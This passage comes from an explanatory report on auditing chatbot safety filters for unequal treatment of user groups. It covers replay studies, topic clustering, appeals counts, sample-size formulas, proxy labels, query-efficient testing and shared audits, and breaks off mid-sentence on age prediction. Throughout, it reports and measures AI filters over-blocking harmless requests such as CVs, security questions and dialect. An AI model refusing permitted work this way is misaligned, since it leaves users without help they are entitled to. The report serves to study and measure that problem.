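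3. The product team encrypts its results in a form that still allows addition, and multiplication by a known number. The ethnicity team multiplies each result by the member's probability of belonging to each group and adds up the products, without being able to read the results.
4. The product team decrypts the totals and divides them to get a rate for each group. Both teams delete the data about individuals.

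To allow for chance, LinkedIn repeats the calculation on 1,000 random resamples of the data, which gives a range of plausible values for each group. It reports a significant disparity if the ranges don't all overlap. Members can opt out of the whole process.

LinkedIn has published results for two systems and found no significant disparity in either. For a system that ranked members, it compared Black, Hispanic and Native American members as a single group with everyone else. For a system that recommended items to members, it compared all six ethnic groups. These tests could have missed a disparity, because two groups' ranges can overlap even when the difference between them is statistically significant, and vague BISG estimates make groups look more alike than they are. In the second test, all six groups also received recommendations of less than 80% of the average quality for the full test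 population. They couldn't all be that far below average if together they made up that population, so the members compared weren't representative of it. LinkedIn had excluded members outside the US and, because of local privacy laws, those in some US states.

On artificial data with known answers, the encrypted system's results for the most complicated test were correct to within 0.0003. This shows that the arithmetic is right, but any errors in the ethnicity estimates will carry through to the results. Testing and debugging also cost LinkedIn at least ten times as much as for an ordinary system.

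Encrypting the calculation does not protect people if the published totals are too detailed. Someone who learns the total for 100 members, and then for the same group without one of them, can subtract to find that person's result. Meta adds noise to prevent this. LinkedIn instead requires a minimum number of people and approval for each measurement.

### Adapting these methods to a chatbot's filter

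None of these companies built its method to check a chatbot's filter, and some of the changes would be substantial.

Airbnb knows whether a booking succeeded, but an auditor has to label a sample of blocked and unblocked messages before calculating the filter's false positive rate.

A measure that LinkedIn calls a false positive rate divides the number of wrongly flagged members by all members of the group. A filter audit should also change this formula, dividing the number of wrongly blocked messages by harmless messages only. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 5% of harmless messages from both group A and group B, but 90% of A's messages are harmless and only 50% of B's. Dividing by all messages gives 4.5% for A and 2.5% for B, which looks like a disparity where none exists. The audit should also limit how much one very active user can affect a group's rate.

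The data may also be split between companies. On Azure, for example, Microsoft runs the filter, while the chatbot's developer knows who the users are. The encrypted matching that LinkedIn uses between two teams could in principle work between two companies, or between a company and a government. A presentation hosted by NIST, the US standards institute, describes an attempt to run a similar Google tool on government systems, using a public dataset of race and ethnicity. One suggested use is to let outsiders audit models without seeing the government's demographic records.

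For most chatbots, Meta's survey is a better starting point than BISG. It doesn't require a surname or address, and the same design could include questions about religion, disability or sexual orientation, where the law allows them. For each respondent, the provider would submit the number of harmless messages sent and the number of those that the filter blocked. The institutions would return both totals for each group, and dividing the blocked total by the sent total would give the group's false positive rate. The main weakness is that people choose whether to answer. The people the filter has blocked most often may have left the service, or may not trust the company with another personal detail.

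A provider that can't ask users which group they belong to can still work out how large a disparity could be. *Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) combines a company's own data with public tables such as a census. Suppose a filter blocks 4% of the harmless messages from a region, and group B sends 20% of the region's harmless messages. If every blocked message came from B, its false positive rate would be 20% and everyone else's would be zero. If none did, B's rate would be zero and everyone else's would be 5%. The disparity could therefore be anything from 20 percentage points against B to 5 in its favour.

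That range is too wide to be very useful, and it would be wider for a smaller group. If B sent only 2% of the harmless messages, its false positive rate could be anything from zero to 100%. In 25,000 simulated cases, Ramineni and colleagues found that the true value always fell within the calculated range. They also tried using the average of all possible values as a single estimate. Its errors nearly cancelled out across the simulations, but in individual cases it was typically off by about 15 percentage points. The range is therefore more reliable, but it still depends on the census matching the chatbot's users, and a service that is popular with students won't have the same mix of users as the region around it.

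### Dialect for finding faults, ethnicity for claims of discrimination

Wang and colleagues argue that the right category depends on the purpose of the audit. For a toxicity filter, dialect may explain more of the system's performance, while a legal audit may have to examine legally protected attributes such as ethnicity. They compare this with Gender Shades, which studied face-analysis software and sorted faces by skin type because ethnic labels change over time and between places.

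A filter processes text, so dialect is often closer than ethnicity to the cause of its mistakes. Suppose a filter blocks 10% of harmless messages in African American English and 2% of all other harmless messages. Black users write 20% of their messages in the dialect, and White users 1%. The filter then blocks 3.6% of Black users' harmless messages and about 2.1% of White users'. The gap is eight percentage points between dialects but only about 1.5 points between ethnic groups, which would be much easier to miss in a small sample. Comparing dialects also helps the provider work out which features of language to investigate, such as the missing verb "to be" in questions that Amazon's shopping assistant misread.

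If Black users say that the filter discriminates against them, the 1.5-point gap is the better measure of what happens to them as a group. The eight-point gap can't replace it, because many Black users rarely or never write to a chatbot in the dialect, and some people who do aren't Black. The auditor needs some evidence of who writes in the dialect before using a fault in the filter to support a claim about a group of people.

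Comparing ethnic groups can also reveal problems unrelated to dialect. If the provider retrains the filter until it treats both kinds of English alike, and it still blocks more harmless messages from Black users, the remaining gap must have another cause, perhaps the topics they write about or the names they mention.

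## Auditing with records of real conversations

A chatbot's provider has users' real messages, often with a log of what its safety system did to each one, whereas an outsider has to guess what people ask. The provider can draw a random sample, which will include requests that no auditor would think to invent, and see whether the prompt filter, the model or the answer filter stopped a message. It can also replay a request with one thing changed. For example, it can rerun a message that the prompt filter blocked, with that filter switched off, to see whether the model would have answered.

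The sample has to include messages that the safety system didn't flag. A provider that keeps only flagged messages can work out what share of its flags were mistakes, but it can't calculate a false positive rate, because it has deleted most of the harmless messages.

### Replaying real prompts under different names

OpenAI's study of ChatGPT is the fullest published account of this method. Eloundou and colleagues took 1.1 million English prompts that paying subscribers had sent between late 2023 and January 2024. They sorted most of them into 66 common tasks, such as writing a cover letter or debugging code. They used only the first message of each conversation, because a different first answer might have changed what the user wrote next. For each prompt they generated answers for two names from each group, which gave four pairs to compare.

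GPT-4o then graded each pair of answers without being told which group had received which. It judged whether a harmful stereotype would result from giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man, from the reverse, or from neither. In earlier trials, the researchers had told GPT-4o who received which answer, and it rated almost every difference a harmful stereotype, even after they swapped the labels.

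Chance was another problem, because a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time. One user asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If the model picks each meaning half the time for everybody, the woman will get teaching projects and the man engineering projects in a quarter of the pairs, and the reverse will happen in another quarter. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted the share of the second kind of pair from the share of the first, which leaves zero when the name makes no difference.

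As mentioned earlier, the rate was under 0.1% for random prompts, but it varied by task. Stories had the most gender stereotypes, with a rate above 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model tested. The other five models stayed below 1% on every task.

GPT-4o was less reliable as a grader for ethnicity than for gender. People rated about 50 pairs for each comparison, and the correlation between their average ratings and GPT-4o's was 0.86 for gender. It was 0.75 for Asian and White names, 0.67 for Black and White names, and 0.34 for Hispanic and White names. Eloundou and colleagues concluded that graders from other companies did no better overall, but Meta's Llama 3.1 405B reached 0.69 on the Hispanic comparison. That comparison had only 43 pairs, so the difference may be partly due to chance. Still, an auditor should try several graders before trusting a low rate of ethnic stereotypes.

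In a smaller test of religion and disability, the researchers replaced the name with a line such as "I'm a Muslim. I live in Canada." Most differences were small, but some were larger, such as those in stories for religious users and career advice for users with impaired hearing or sight.

Outsiders can copy part of this method. OpenAI published the wording it uses to pass a user's custom instructions to the model, and outsiders can replay real chats from public collections. But ChatGPT can also learn a name through its memory feature, which outsiders can't reproduce exactly. In GPT-4o mini, stereotypes were roughly twice as common when the name came from memory, so an outsider's audit could miss about half of them.

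### Using replay to measure refusals

The study measured differences between answers, not errors by filters. Eloundou and colleagues removed refusals from the main analysis because randomly refusing 1% of prompts would produce many unequal pairs and obscure a stereotype rate of 0.1%. They say they checked refusal rates separately but give no figures.

With a few changes, the same replay could measure refusals:

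1. Draw a random sample of prompts, including blocked ones, and have people who don't know the outcome mark which are harmless.
2. Send each harmless prompt through the whole safety system, once with a name from each group.
3. Record which part of the system stopped the request, and check the remaining answers for soft refusals.
4. Count the pairs in which only one group's request failed, separately for each group, and subtract.

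Suppose the system refuses 1.0% of harmless requests from Emily and 1.2% from Fatima, independently and at random. In 100,000 pairs of requests, one from each user, it will refuse only Fatima in about 1,188 pairs and only Emily in about 988, a disparity of 0.2 percentage points.

A stored name can affect only the parts of the system that receive it. If the prompt filter reads only the message, changing the name on the account can't change its decision, so the replay will show no disparity even if the filter treats some names in messages worse than others. To test that filter, the auditor has to edit the message, for instance by changing the name on a CV or replacing a mosque with a church. Eloundou and colleagues excluded the few prompts that mentioned the user's name or revealed their gender or race, which suited their question, but an audit of filters needs those prompts.

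Replay misses differences in how people write, so the provider should also compare the original decisions across groups. If the filter blocked 4% of harmless messages in Spanish and 2% in English, the disparity is clear without replay. The provider can then use replay to help find the cause, for example by translating the blocked Spanish messages into English and resending them.

### Checking flags by topic

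Tamkin and colleagues used Clio, Anthropic's tool for grouping conversations by topic, to examine the original decisions of Anthropic's safety classifiers on 500,000 Claude conversations from two weeks in autumn 2024. A model summarised each conversation, and Clio grouped similar summaries into clusters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also gave each conversation a concern score from 1 (harmless) to 5. For each cluster, the researchers compared the average concern score with the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged.

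The correlation between concern scores and classifier flags was 0.71, so the two usually agreed on which topics were worrying. The clusters where they disagreed were more useful. Many flags and a low concern score suggest over-blocking, which is how Anthropic discovered the problem with CVs. The classifiers also wrongly flagged security-related programming questions and conversations about choosing a profile picture. A high score with few flags suggests under-blocking, as in one cluster of "unconstrained" role-play on sensitive themes, where the classifiers flagged only 31% of conversations. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49, so a provider could afford to repeat the analysis often.

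The method depends on the concern scores, which the researchers treated as the truth. In a check of 200 conversations, the scores correlated with human ratings at 0.84. That's good overall, but it doesn't show that the scores are equally good for every group. If the model and the classifiers both misread a dialect as threatening, the audit won't detect the mistake.

Sorting by topic can also hide a disparity within a topic. Suppose a cluster contains 10,000 harmless requests for help with a CV, and 1,000 of the CVs mention a mosque. The filter flags 200 of those and 300 of the other 9,000. The overall flag rate for the cluster is 5%, but the rate is 20% for CVs that mention a mosque and about 3% for the rest.

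Clio can sort conversations by language, so Anthropic could compare how often its classifiers flag CVs in Spanish and in English, but the published analysis compares only topics. Anthropic designed the 2024 version so that it couldn't analyse conversations by geography, as one of several protections for privacy and civil liberties. This makes it harder to use Clio to study what people in a particular country talk about, but it also prevents an auditor from finding out with Clio whether the classifiers flag Nigerians more often than Canadians for similar requests in English.

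### Published error rates by language

Neither OpenAI's study nor Anthropic's compares filter errors between groups of users. More generally, Gabani (2026), in *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, describes public evidence from real deployments as thin, because publishing details can help people evade detection. That's a good reason to keep a filter's exact rules secret, but a table of false positive rates by language would reveal much less.

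The largest social media platforms already have to publish something similar. The EU's Digital Services Act requires them to report the accuracy of their automated moderation for each official EU language. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked eight platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages. X covered seven, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, which in Belgium would mix Dutch, French and German speakers. (The study contradicts itself about LinkedIn.)

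Accuracy is also a poor measure to require, because a filter can be highly accurate and still miss most of the content it should catch. If 1% of posts break the rules, a filter that never blocks anything is 99% accurate. YouTube reported that its moderation of users' content was 98.9% accurate but caught only 0.15% of the content it should have caught, though the second figure may be a reporting error. To show that its filter works equally well in Polish and English, a provider should publish the false positive and false negative rates for each language.

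### Appeals and overturned bans

Appeals are useful because they come from people who think the system made a mistake, and they may reveal problems nobody had thought to test for. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) gives counts for the second half of 2024, and Anthropic has since published the same counts for later periods.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals ÷ bans | Overturned ÷ appeals |
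|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

The share of successful appeals more than tripled between the last two periods. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit them. The counts don't show which. Not every overturned ban is a filter's mistake, since Anthropic also bans accounts for other reasons, such as an unsupported location.

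These counts also omit people who were wrongly banned but never appealed, and there may be many of them. In the first half of 2026, bans outnumbered appeals by about 11 million. Many of the accounts whose owners didn't appeal may have belonged to spammers who knew why they were banned. But if 1% of these 11 million bans were mistakes, that would be 110,000 people, more than twice the number who won an appeal.

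Counting successful appeals can also mislead an auditor about which group is worse off. Suppose a provider wrongly bans 1,000 people from group A and 2,000 from group B. In group A 20% appeal, but in group B only 5% do, perhaps because the form isn't in their language or they don't expect a fair hearing. If 80% of appeals succeed in both groups, the provider overturns 160 bans for A and 80 for B. An auditor who counted only overturned bans would conclude that group B had half as many wrongful bans as group A, when it actually had twice as many.

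The success rate also depends on the procedure. The Appeals Centre Europe, an outside body that reviews decisions by social media platforms, ruled against the platforms in more than three quarters of its decisions, according to Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe's First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. In some of those cases it ruled for the user only because the platform hadn't sent the content, so its rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's 10.6%.

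A provider can avoid most of these problems by reviewing a random sample of bans from each group, whether or not anyone appealed. The reviewers shouldn't know which group an account belongs to or whether its owner appealed. The same method works for blocked messages and hidden flags, which users may have no way to appeal.

### People who change their questions or leave

Even a complete set of records covers only what people chose to send. Someone whose harmless questions keep getting blocked may stop asking them, and the records will then show fewer harmless questions being blocked, although the filter hasn't changed.

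Suppose 10% of a group's harmless messages are about discrimination they have faced. The filter blocks 30% of these and 1% of the group's other harmless messages, so its false positive rate for the group is 3.9%. After a few months, people have learned to avoid the subject, and it makes up only 2% of their harmless messages, so the false positive rate falls to about 1.6%. An auditor who compared the two periods might conclude that the filter had improved, but the users are worse off than the new figure suggests, because they have given up on getting help with something that matters to them.

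Users who leave have a similar effect. Suppose 1,000 users all send the same number of harmless messages. The filter blocks 20% of messages from the 100 who write in a certain dialect and 1% of everyone else's, or 2.9% overall. If 80 of those 100 leave, the overall rate drops to 1.4%.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic measured these reactions in the studies described here, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Some users instead reword a blocked request and send it again. Five failed attempts at one question would count as five blocked messages, which exaggerates the number of requests affected. An auditor should therefore count distinct requests as well as messages.

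Auditors can reduce the distortion by looking at new users' first few messages, sent before those users have learned what the filter blocks. They can also run a new filter for a few weeks without letting it block anything, and record what it would have blocked. Users can't adapt to a filter that doesn't affect them, though they may still avoid subjects that an older filter blocked.

A provider could also measure how many people a mistaken block drives away. Suppose a filter blocks messages that score 0.70 or more. People whose harmless messages scored 0.69 are probably very similar to people whose harmless messages scored 0.71, but the filter blocked only the second set. If 60% of the first set and 50% of the second are still using the chatbot a month later, the block probably drove away about 10 in 100 of the people it affected. The provider could repeat this comparison for each group of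 users. If a mistaken block drives away 5 in 100 users from group A but 15 in 100 from group B, the filter harms group B more, even when the false positive rates are equal.

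## How much data an audit needs and how wrong group labels distort it

Suppose an audit finds that a filter wrongly blocked 3 of 150 harmless messages from one group and 1 of 150 from another. The first rate is three times the second, but if the filter had blocked one fewer message from the first group and one more from the second, the rates would be equal. To tell a real disparity from chance, an auditor has to work out in advance how many messages to test. Even a huge sample will give the wrong answer if too many messages have the wrong group label.

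### Calculating the sample size

The calculation starts with two risks. Auditors usually accept a 5% chance of reporting a disparity when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real disparity of a given size (the power). The number of harmless messages needed from each group is then:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two false positive rates the auditor wants to tell apart. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

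To tell a 2% rate of wrongly blocked messages from a 1% rate, the auditor needs 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) ÷ 0.0001, or about 2,300 messages per group. Telling 0.2% from 0.1% takes about 23,500 per group. In both cases the auditor can expect about 46 wrongly blocked messages from one group and 23 from the other. The precision of an audit depends mainly on how many mistakes it finds, so auditing a filter that makes fewer mistakes takes more messages.

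An audit needs much more data when one group is small. If a group sends 1% of the harmless messages, a random sample needs about 2.35 million harmless messages to include 23,500 from that group. The extra messages from everyone else reduce the total needed to about 1.6 million if the smaller group has the 0.2% rate. A provider that already knows users' groups can avoid most of this work by drawing equal numbers of messages from each group.

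Reviewers can label all the blocked messages, which are few, and only a random sample of the rest to estimate how many of those are harmless.

Matched prompts need smaller samples because the two requests in a pair differ only in the sign of identity. Suppose a filter blocks only Fatima's version in 1.1% of pairs and only Emily's in 0.1%. The disparity is one percentage point, as in the first example, but an audit needs only about 940 pairs to detect it.

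### Five things that complicate the calculation

**Intersecting groups.** Wang, Clark and Peña (2026), in *Equitable Intelligence in Practice*, tested whether three open models acting as librarians answered emails differently depending on the sender's name. They combined two sexes with six ethnic categories, so each run of 500 emails had only 41 or 42 from each of the 12 groups. They compared the wording of the answers, and every answer provides some evidence about wording, but 42 messages would be far too few to measure refusals. If a model refused 2% of a group's harmless requests, there would be a 43% chance of seeing no refusals in 42 messages.

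The usual solution is to decide in advance which combinations of groups matter and collect more messages from the small ones. If that's impossible, a multilevel model can make the estimate for, say, Hispanic women less noisy by pulling it towards what the results for women and for Hispanic people would predict. But this can hide a problem that affects only Hispanic women.

Comparing twelve groups with one another makes 66 pairs, so at the 5% level about three will look significantly different by chance alone. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which leaves about 0.076% for each. At that threshold, telling a 2% rate from a 1% rate takes about 5,200 messages per group.

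The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict, and is designed to keep false alarms to an average of at most 5% of the reported disparities. The auditor ranks the 66 comparisons by *p*-value, which is the probability of seeing a gap at least that large if the true rates were equal. The threshold is 0.05 ÷ 66 for the smallest *p*-value, twice that for the second smallest, and so on. The auditor reports every comparison up to the last one that falls below its threshold, including any earlier ones that missed theirs.

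Checking the results every day and stopping as soon as one is significant also counts as making many comparisons, so the auditor should fix the sample size beforehand or use a method designed for repeated checks.

If someone's writing style triggers a filter, the filter may block many of that person's messages, so ten messages from one user give an auditor less information than one message from each of ten users. The standard correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of messages per user and ρ measures how similar one user's results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With ten messages per user and a ρ of 0.2, the auditor needs 2.8 times as many messages as with one message per user. The auditor can instead keep one random message from each user.

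| Telling 2% from 1% | Harmless messages per group |
|---|---|
| One comparison, one message per user | 2,300 |
| 66 comparisons, one message per user | 5,200 |
| One comparison, ten messages per user | 6,500 |
| 66 comparisons, ten messages per user | 14,600 |

When a model's answers vary between runs, the auditor can send each prompt several times and record the share of refusals. Repeats add less information than new prompts, so the auditor should treat them like several messages from one user. It also helps to run the whole test twice for the same group to see how large a gap can arise by chance.

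**Models that change during the audit.** Suppose an auditor tests group A's prompts in the first week and group B's in the second, and the provider makes the filter less strict in between. The filter will seem to favour group B. To prevent this, the auditor should mix the groups' prompts in random order and record the model's version if the provider discloses it. Sending a fixed set of prompts every day will reveal most changes. If the results for those prompts suddenly shift, the auditor should analyse the data from before and after the shift separately.

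### When group labels are wrong

Suppose a filter blocks 4% of harmless messages from group B and 2% from group A. The auditor has estimated everyone's group from a proxy, such as a surname. Of the messages labelled B, 80% really come from B, and of those labelled A, 90% really come from A. The auditor will measure:

- labelled B: 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 2% = 3.6%
- labelled A: 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 4% = 2.2%

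The measured gap is 1.4 percentage points instead of 2, because each labelled group contains some members of the other. In general, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by a factor equal to the sum of the two accuracies minus one, here 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7. An auditor who knows the accuracies can divide 1.4 by 0.7 to recover the true gap. But detecting the smaller gap takes about 2,250 messages per group rather than 1,140.

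Real proxies can be worse than this. Xin and colleagues estimated the ethnicity of 1.85 million voters in North Carolina from their names and addresses, then compared the estimates with what the voters had reported. Of the voters labelled Black, 73.9% had reported being Black, as had 10.7% of those labelled White. If a filter had a false positive rate of 4% for Black users and 2% for everyone else, these labels would shrink the measured gap from 2 percentage points to about 1.3.

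The calculation assumes that, within each group, the filter blocks people equally often whether the proxy labels them correctly or not. If that isn't true, the measured gap can be too large or too small. Throughout the next table, the true block rate is 4% for group B and 2% for group A. The label accuracies are the same as before, and the proxy identifies half of group B.

| B's members identified | B's members missed | Measured for B | Measured for A | Measured gap |
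|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% blocked | 4% blocked | 3.6% | 2.2% | 1.4 points |
| 6% blocked | 2% blocked | 5.2% | 2.0% | 3.2 points |
| 3% blocked | 5% blocked | 2.8% | 2.3% | 0.5 points |

The second row might describe a proxy based on addresses, which mostly identifies people in neighbourhoods where B is the majority. These people may be more likely to write in a dialect that the filter over-blocks. The third row could arise if the proxy works badly for young people and the filter over-blocks their slang.

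*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) shows how wrong group labels distort an audit, using an invented bank that approves every loan in a rich neighbourhood and none in a poor one. Group A makes up 70% of the rich neighbourhood and 30% of the poor one, and group B makes up the rest. The true approval rates are 70% for group A and 30% for group B, a gap of 40 points. But an auditor who assigns everyone to their neighbourhood's largest group will measure 100% and 0%.

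They then took about 17 million real US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, in which applicants had stated their ethnicity, and estimated each applicant's ethnicity from location alone. One method assigned applicants to a group only if that group's share of the local population was above a cut-off. This exaggerated the approval gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, because lenders approved Black and Hispanic applicants less often in areas where their own group predominated. Raising the cut-off from 50% to 90% increased the exaggeration and left 63% of applicants without a label.

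The other method used the probabilities as weights. It underestimated the gaps, because it can't detect differences between neighbours, and White applicants tended to do better than their Black and Hispanic neighbours.

The true gap doesn't always lie between the two estimates. In another invented example from Chen and colleagues, the bank slightly favours group B within each neighbourhood. The true gap is 10 points in A's favour, but the cut-off method gives 46 and weighting gives about 18.

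Xin and colleagues found that proxy labels overstated one gap and understated another in the same dataset. They gave each North Carolina voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same postcode. When voters were grouped by the race they reported, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than White voters'. Mixing the groups through mislabelling would alone have shrunk this gap to $1.71, but the gap measured with proxy labels was $3.42. For Asian voters, the proxy labels reduced the gap from $2.04 to $1.77.

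An auditor should therefore check both how often a proxy is right and, if some users have stated their group, whether the false positive rate is similar for the group members it identifies and those it misses. If the rates are similar, the simple correction should work. If not, the auditor can at least tell which way the error probably goes.

### Bounds without individual labels

*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) proves that even unlimited data can't determine the size of a disparity if the auditor knows people's groups only through an imperfect proxy. Many different disparities would produce the same data. An auditor can get a single answer by assuming that, among people with the same proxy value, group is unrelated to blocking, but that is unlikely to be true when the proxy is a surname and postcode.

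Without that assumption, the auditor can still calculate the range of possible disparities. In each area, the number of blocked messages from group B can't exceed either the total number of blocked messages or the number of messages from B. It also can't be less than the total number of blocked messages minus the number of messages from everyone else. Adding up these limits across areas gives the range.

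In the region from the earlier discussion of bounds, the disparity could be anything from 20 points against group B to 5 points in its favour. The region's 10,000 harmless messages can be divided between a small area with 2,000, of which the filter blocks 160, and a large area with 8,000, of which it blocks 240. The range of possible disparities then depends on how completely the groups are separated between the two areas.

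| B's share in the small area | B's share in the large area | Possible disparity |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.5% | 5 points in B's favour to 17.5 against |
| 99% | 0.25% | 3.75 to 6.25 points against B |

A proxy that is 90% right hardly narrows the range of possible false positive rates. Group A sends 200 messages from the small area, so all 160 messages blocked there could have come from A. When the proxy is 99% right, group A sends only 20 messages from that area, so at least 140 of the blocked messages must have come from B. Because filters block few harmless messages, bounds on their false positive rates are usually wide unless the proxy is almost perfect.

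Kallus and colleagues found similar results with real data. When they used location and income as proxies for race in mortgage lending, the ranges were wide. Genetic data gave much narrower ranges in a study of doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, but no chatbot provider should collect such data.

The bounds in the simulations by Ramineni and colleagues were 57 percentage points wide on average. Those simulations used only three yes-or-no variables, and the method gets much slower with more variables.

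Wide bounds can still settle a question if the whole range between them falls on one side of a threshold. In one test on US income data, every possible ratio between women's and men's rates of favourable predictions was below 0.8, a common warning level for discrimination in US employment. An auditor could report that a problem existed without knowing its exact size.

### When group labels are missing

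People whom the filter has often blocked may be less willing to state their group. Suppose half of group B's users answer a survey that asks for their group. The filter wrongly blocks 2% of their harmless messages, but 6% of those from the half who don't answer. If both halves send the same number of harmless messages, the true rate for group B is 4%. An auditor who has only the survey to identify groups will measure 2%, and will find no disparity if group A's rate is also 2%.

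The standard correction for survey non-response gives more weight to respondents who resemble the people who didn't answer, for example in country, language and length of membership. It works only if the filter treats respondents and non-respondents with the same characteristics alike. The provider can partly check this because it knows whose messages the filter blocked, even when it doesn't know their group. If it samples and labels messages from respondents and non-respondents and finds a higher false positive rate for non-respondents, the survey probably misses some of the harm.

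In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025), missing group labels seemed to matter less to an audit's recommendation than the choice of random seed. Tomar used US census survey data to predict outcomes such as employment, and had the audit recommend one of five methods for building the prediction model, four of which were designed to reduce disparities or make the model more robust. Hiding some or all of the race and sex labels changed the recommendation in 37.3% of cases, while rerunning the audit with complete labels and a different random seed changed it in 53.8%.

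When every label was missing, two of the fairness methods did exactly the same thing as ordinary training, so some changes in the recommendation were only switches between identical models. The recommendation changed in 60.2% of cases, more often than after a rerun, but in 43.7% when identical models were counted as one.

Tomar hid the labels only from the methods that build the model and used all of them to measure disparities and choose the winner, so the results don't show that missing labels are harmless. An auditor who lacks labels can't measure the disparities properly. The reruns also used different samples of people, so they overstate how much the random seed matters by itself.

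An audit can be unstable even when its labels are complete. Tomar found that in 58.4% of baseline comparisons, the combination of race and sex with the lowest accuracy differed between ordinary models that varied only in their run seed. Before reporting that a filter treats Asian men worst, for instance, an auditor should check whether the same is true in a second sample.

### Testing with fewer queries

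An outside auditor may have to pay for each query or face a daily limit. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, reduce the number of queries by choosing them carefully. Their method, BAFA, starts with a large pool of texts for which the auditor already knows the correct answer and the group:

1. The auditor sends a small, balanced selection to the system and records its scores.
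2. The auditor trains two small language models to reproduce those scores closely. One model makes the disparity across the whole pool as large as possible, and the other makes it as small as possible.
3. The auditor sends the system the texts on which the two models disagree most, because those scores will do most to rule out one of the extremes.
4. The auditor repeats steps 2 and 3 until the two extremes are close together.

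The experiments measured the gap in AUC, which reflects how well a system ranks texts, and compared BAFA with ordinary sampling that balances the groups. The table shows how many queries each method needed to bring its average error below the target.

| System | Target error in AUC | BAFA | Balanced sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech filter | 2 points | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate speech filter | 5 points | 80 | 452 |
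| GPT-4.1-mini guessing occupations | 2 points | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini guessing occupations | 5 points | 148 | 212 |

The largest saving, a factor of 41, was for a filter that the researchers had deliberately made very biased. That factor is uncertain, because the 95% interval for balanced sampling ran from 1,268 to 7,652 queries. Most of the saving didn't depend on choosing queries cleverly, since 457 queries were enough when the researchers trained the two models on an ordinary balanced sample.

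For GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model much larger than the two small ones, BAFA reduced the number of queries needed about fivefold at the stricter target and only slightly at the looser one. BAFA was also less accurate than ordinary sampling for the first 100 to 120 queries.

BAFA needs a system that returns scores, which rules out most chatbots. It also needs a labelled pool, about 50,000 texts in each of these tests, and a lot of computation. It therefore saves queries but not labelling, which is often the main expense for a provider that already has logs. As explained earlier, similar AUCs also don't guarantee similar false positive rates. Hartmann and colleagues say their approach could be extended to error rates at a fixed cut-off, but they haven't tested this.

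### Sharing an audit

Several organisations can also combine their results. If 20 charities each have 1,200 harmless messages from each of two groups, together they have 24,000 per group, enough to tell a block rate of 0.2% from one of 0.1%. Each charity can report just how many messages it tested from each group and how many of those the filter blocked, without sharing any private messages.

The charities should add up these counts before calculating the rates, rather than average their results. Biswas and colleagues divided the Civil Comments dataset among 20 simulated auditors. When the auditors had similar mixes of comments, the middle 90% of their estimates of the gap spanned 14 percentage points. When the mixes were very different, the estimates spanned 181 points, and many auditors found a gap in the wrong direction. Adding up the counts gave exactly the same gap as a single auditor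 with all the comments would have found.

However, cheating is easy when auditors share only counts. Two dishonest auditors among 20 honest ones could invent counts that made a filter with a gap of 23 points look fair. The researchers defined fair as a gap of at most 5 points.

The defence, Auditopus, has every auditor send 300 queries per round and report the new counts. It compares each auditor's latest counts with that auditor's earlier ones and gives less weight to counts that don't fit. It doesn't compare auditors with each other, because that would make an honest charity that works with an unusual community look suspicious.

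Tests of the defence used short biographies, with 20 honest auditors and between one and 19 dishonest ones. Unfair models passed as fair in 3% of audits with the defence and 97% without it. The average error fell from 15.8 percentage points to 3.4. The defence was less effective when disparities were small, and a model with a true gap of 6.3 points passed as fair in 9% of audits.

The cheats in these tests were detected because they kept changing their invented counts to cancel out the honest ones. A cheat who invented plausible results at the start and kept to them would probably look consistent. The participants also have to be organisations that know each other's identities, so that nobody can join under many names.

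Biswas and colleagues measured how much the defence reduced errors, not how many queries sharing saves. Sharing divides the work but doesn't reduce the total number of messages needed. They also compared only block rates. To compare false positive rates, all the auditors would have to label messages the same way, or differences between their reviewers could look like differences between groups.

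## Age checks: a safety system that sorts users by group

An age check deliberately estimates a demographic attribute, and the provider then applies stricter rules to users classified as minors. By contrast, a filter that blocks more messages from one ethnic group usually does so by accident, because it has no data on users' ethnicity. A 15-year-old and a 40-year-old should sometimes get different answers, so a disparity between them isn't a fault in itself. An auditor has to check whether the system mistakes adults for minors, or minors for adults, more often in some groups than in others.

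An ordinary audit can overlook mistakes in estimating a user's age. Suppose ChatGPT takes a 40-year-old novelist for a teenager and refuses to act out a violent scene with her. An auditor who compares the refusal with the rules for her account will find nothing wrong, because her account is under the rules for teenagers and the refusal follows them.

### How ChatGPT estimates age

OpenAI announced its plan in September 2025, in *Building towards age prediction*, and began rolling the system out the following January. It works like this:

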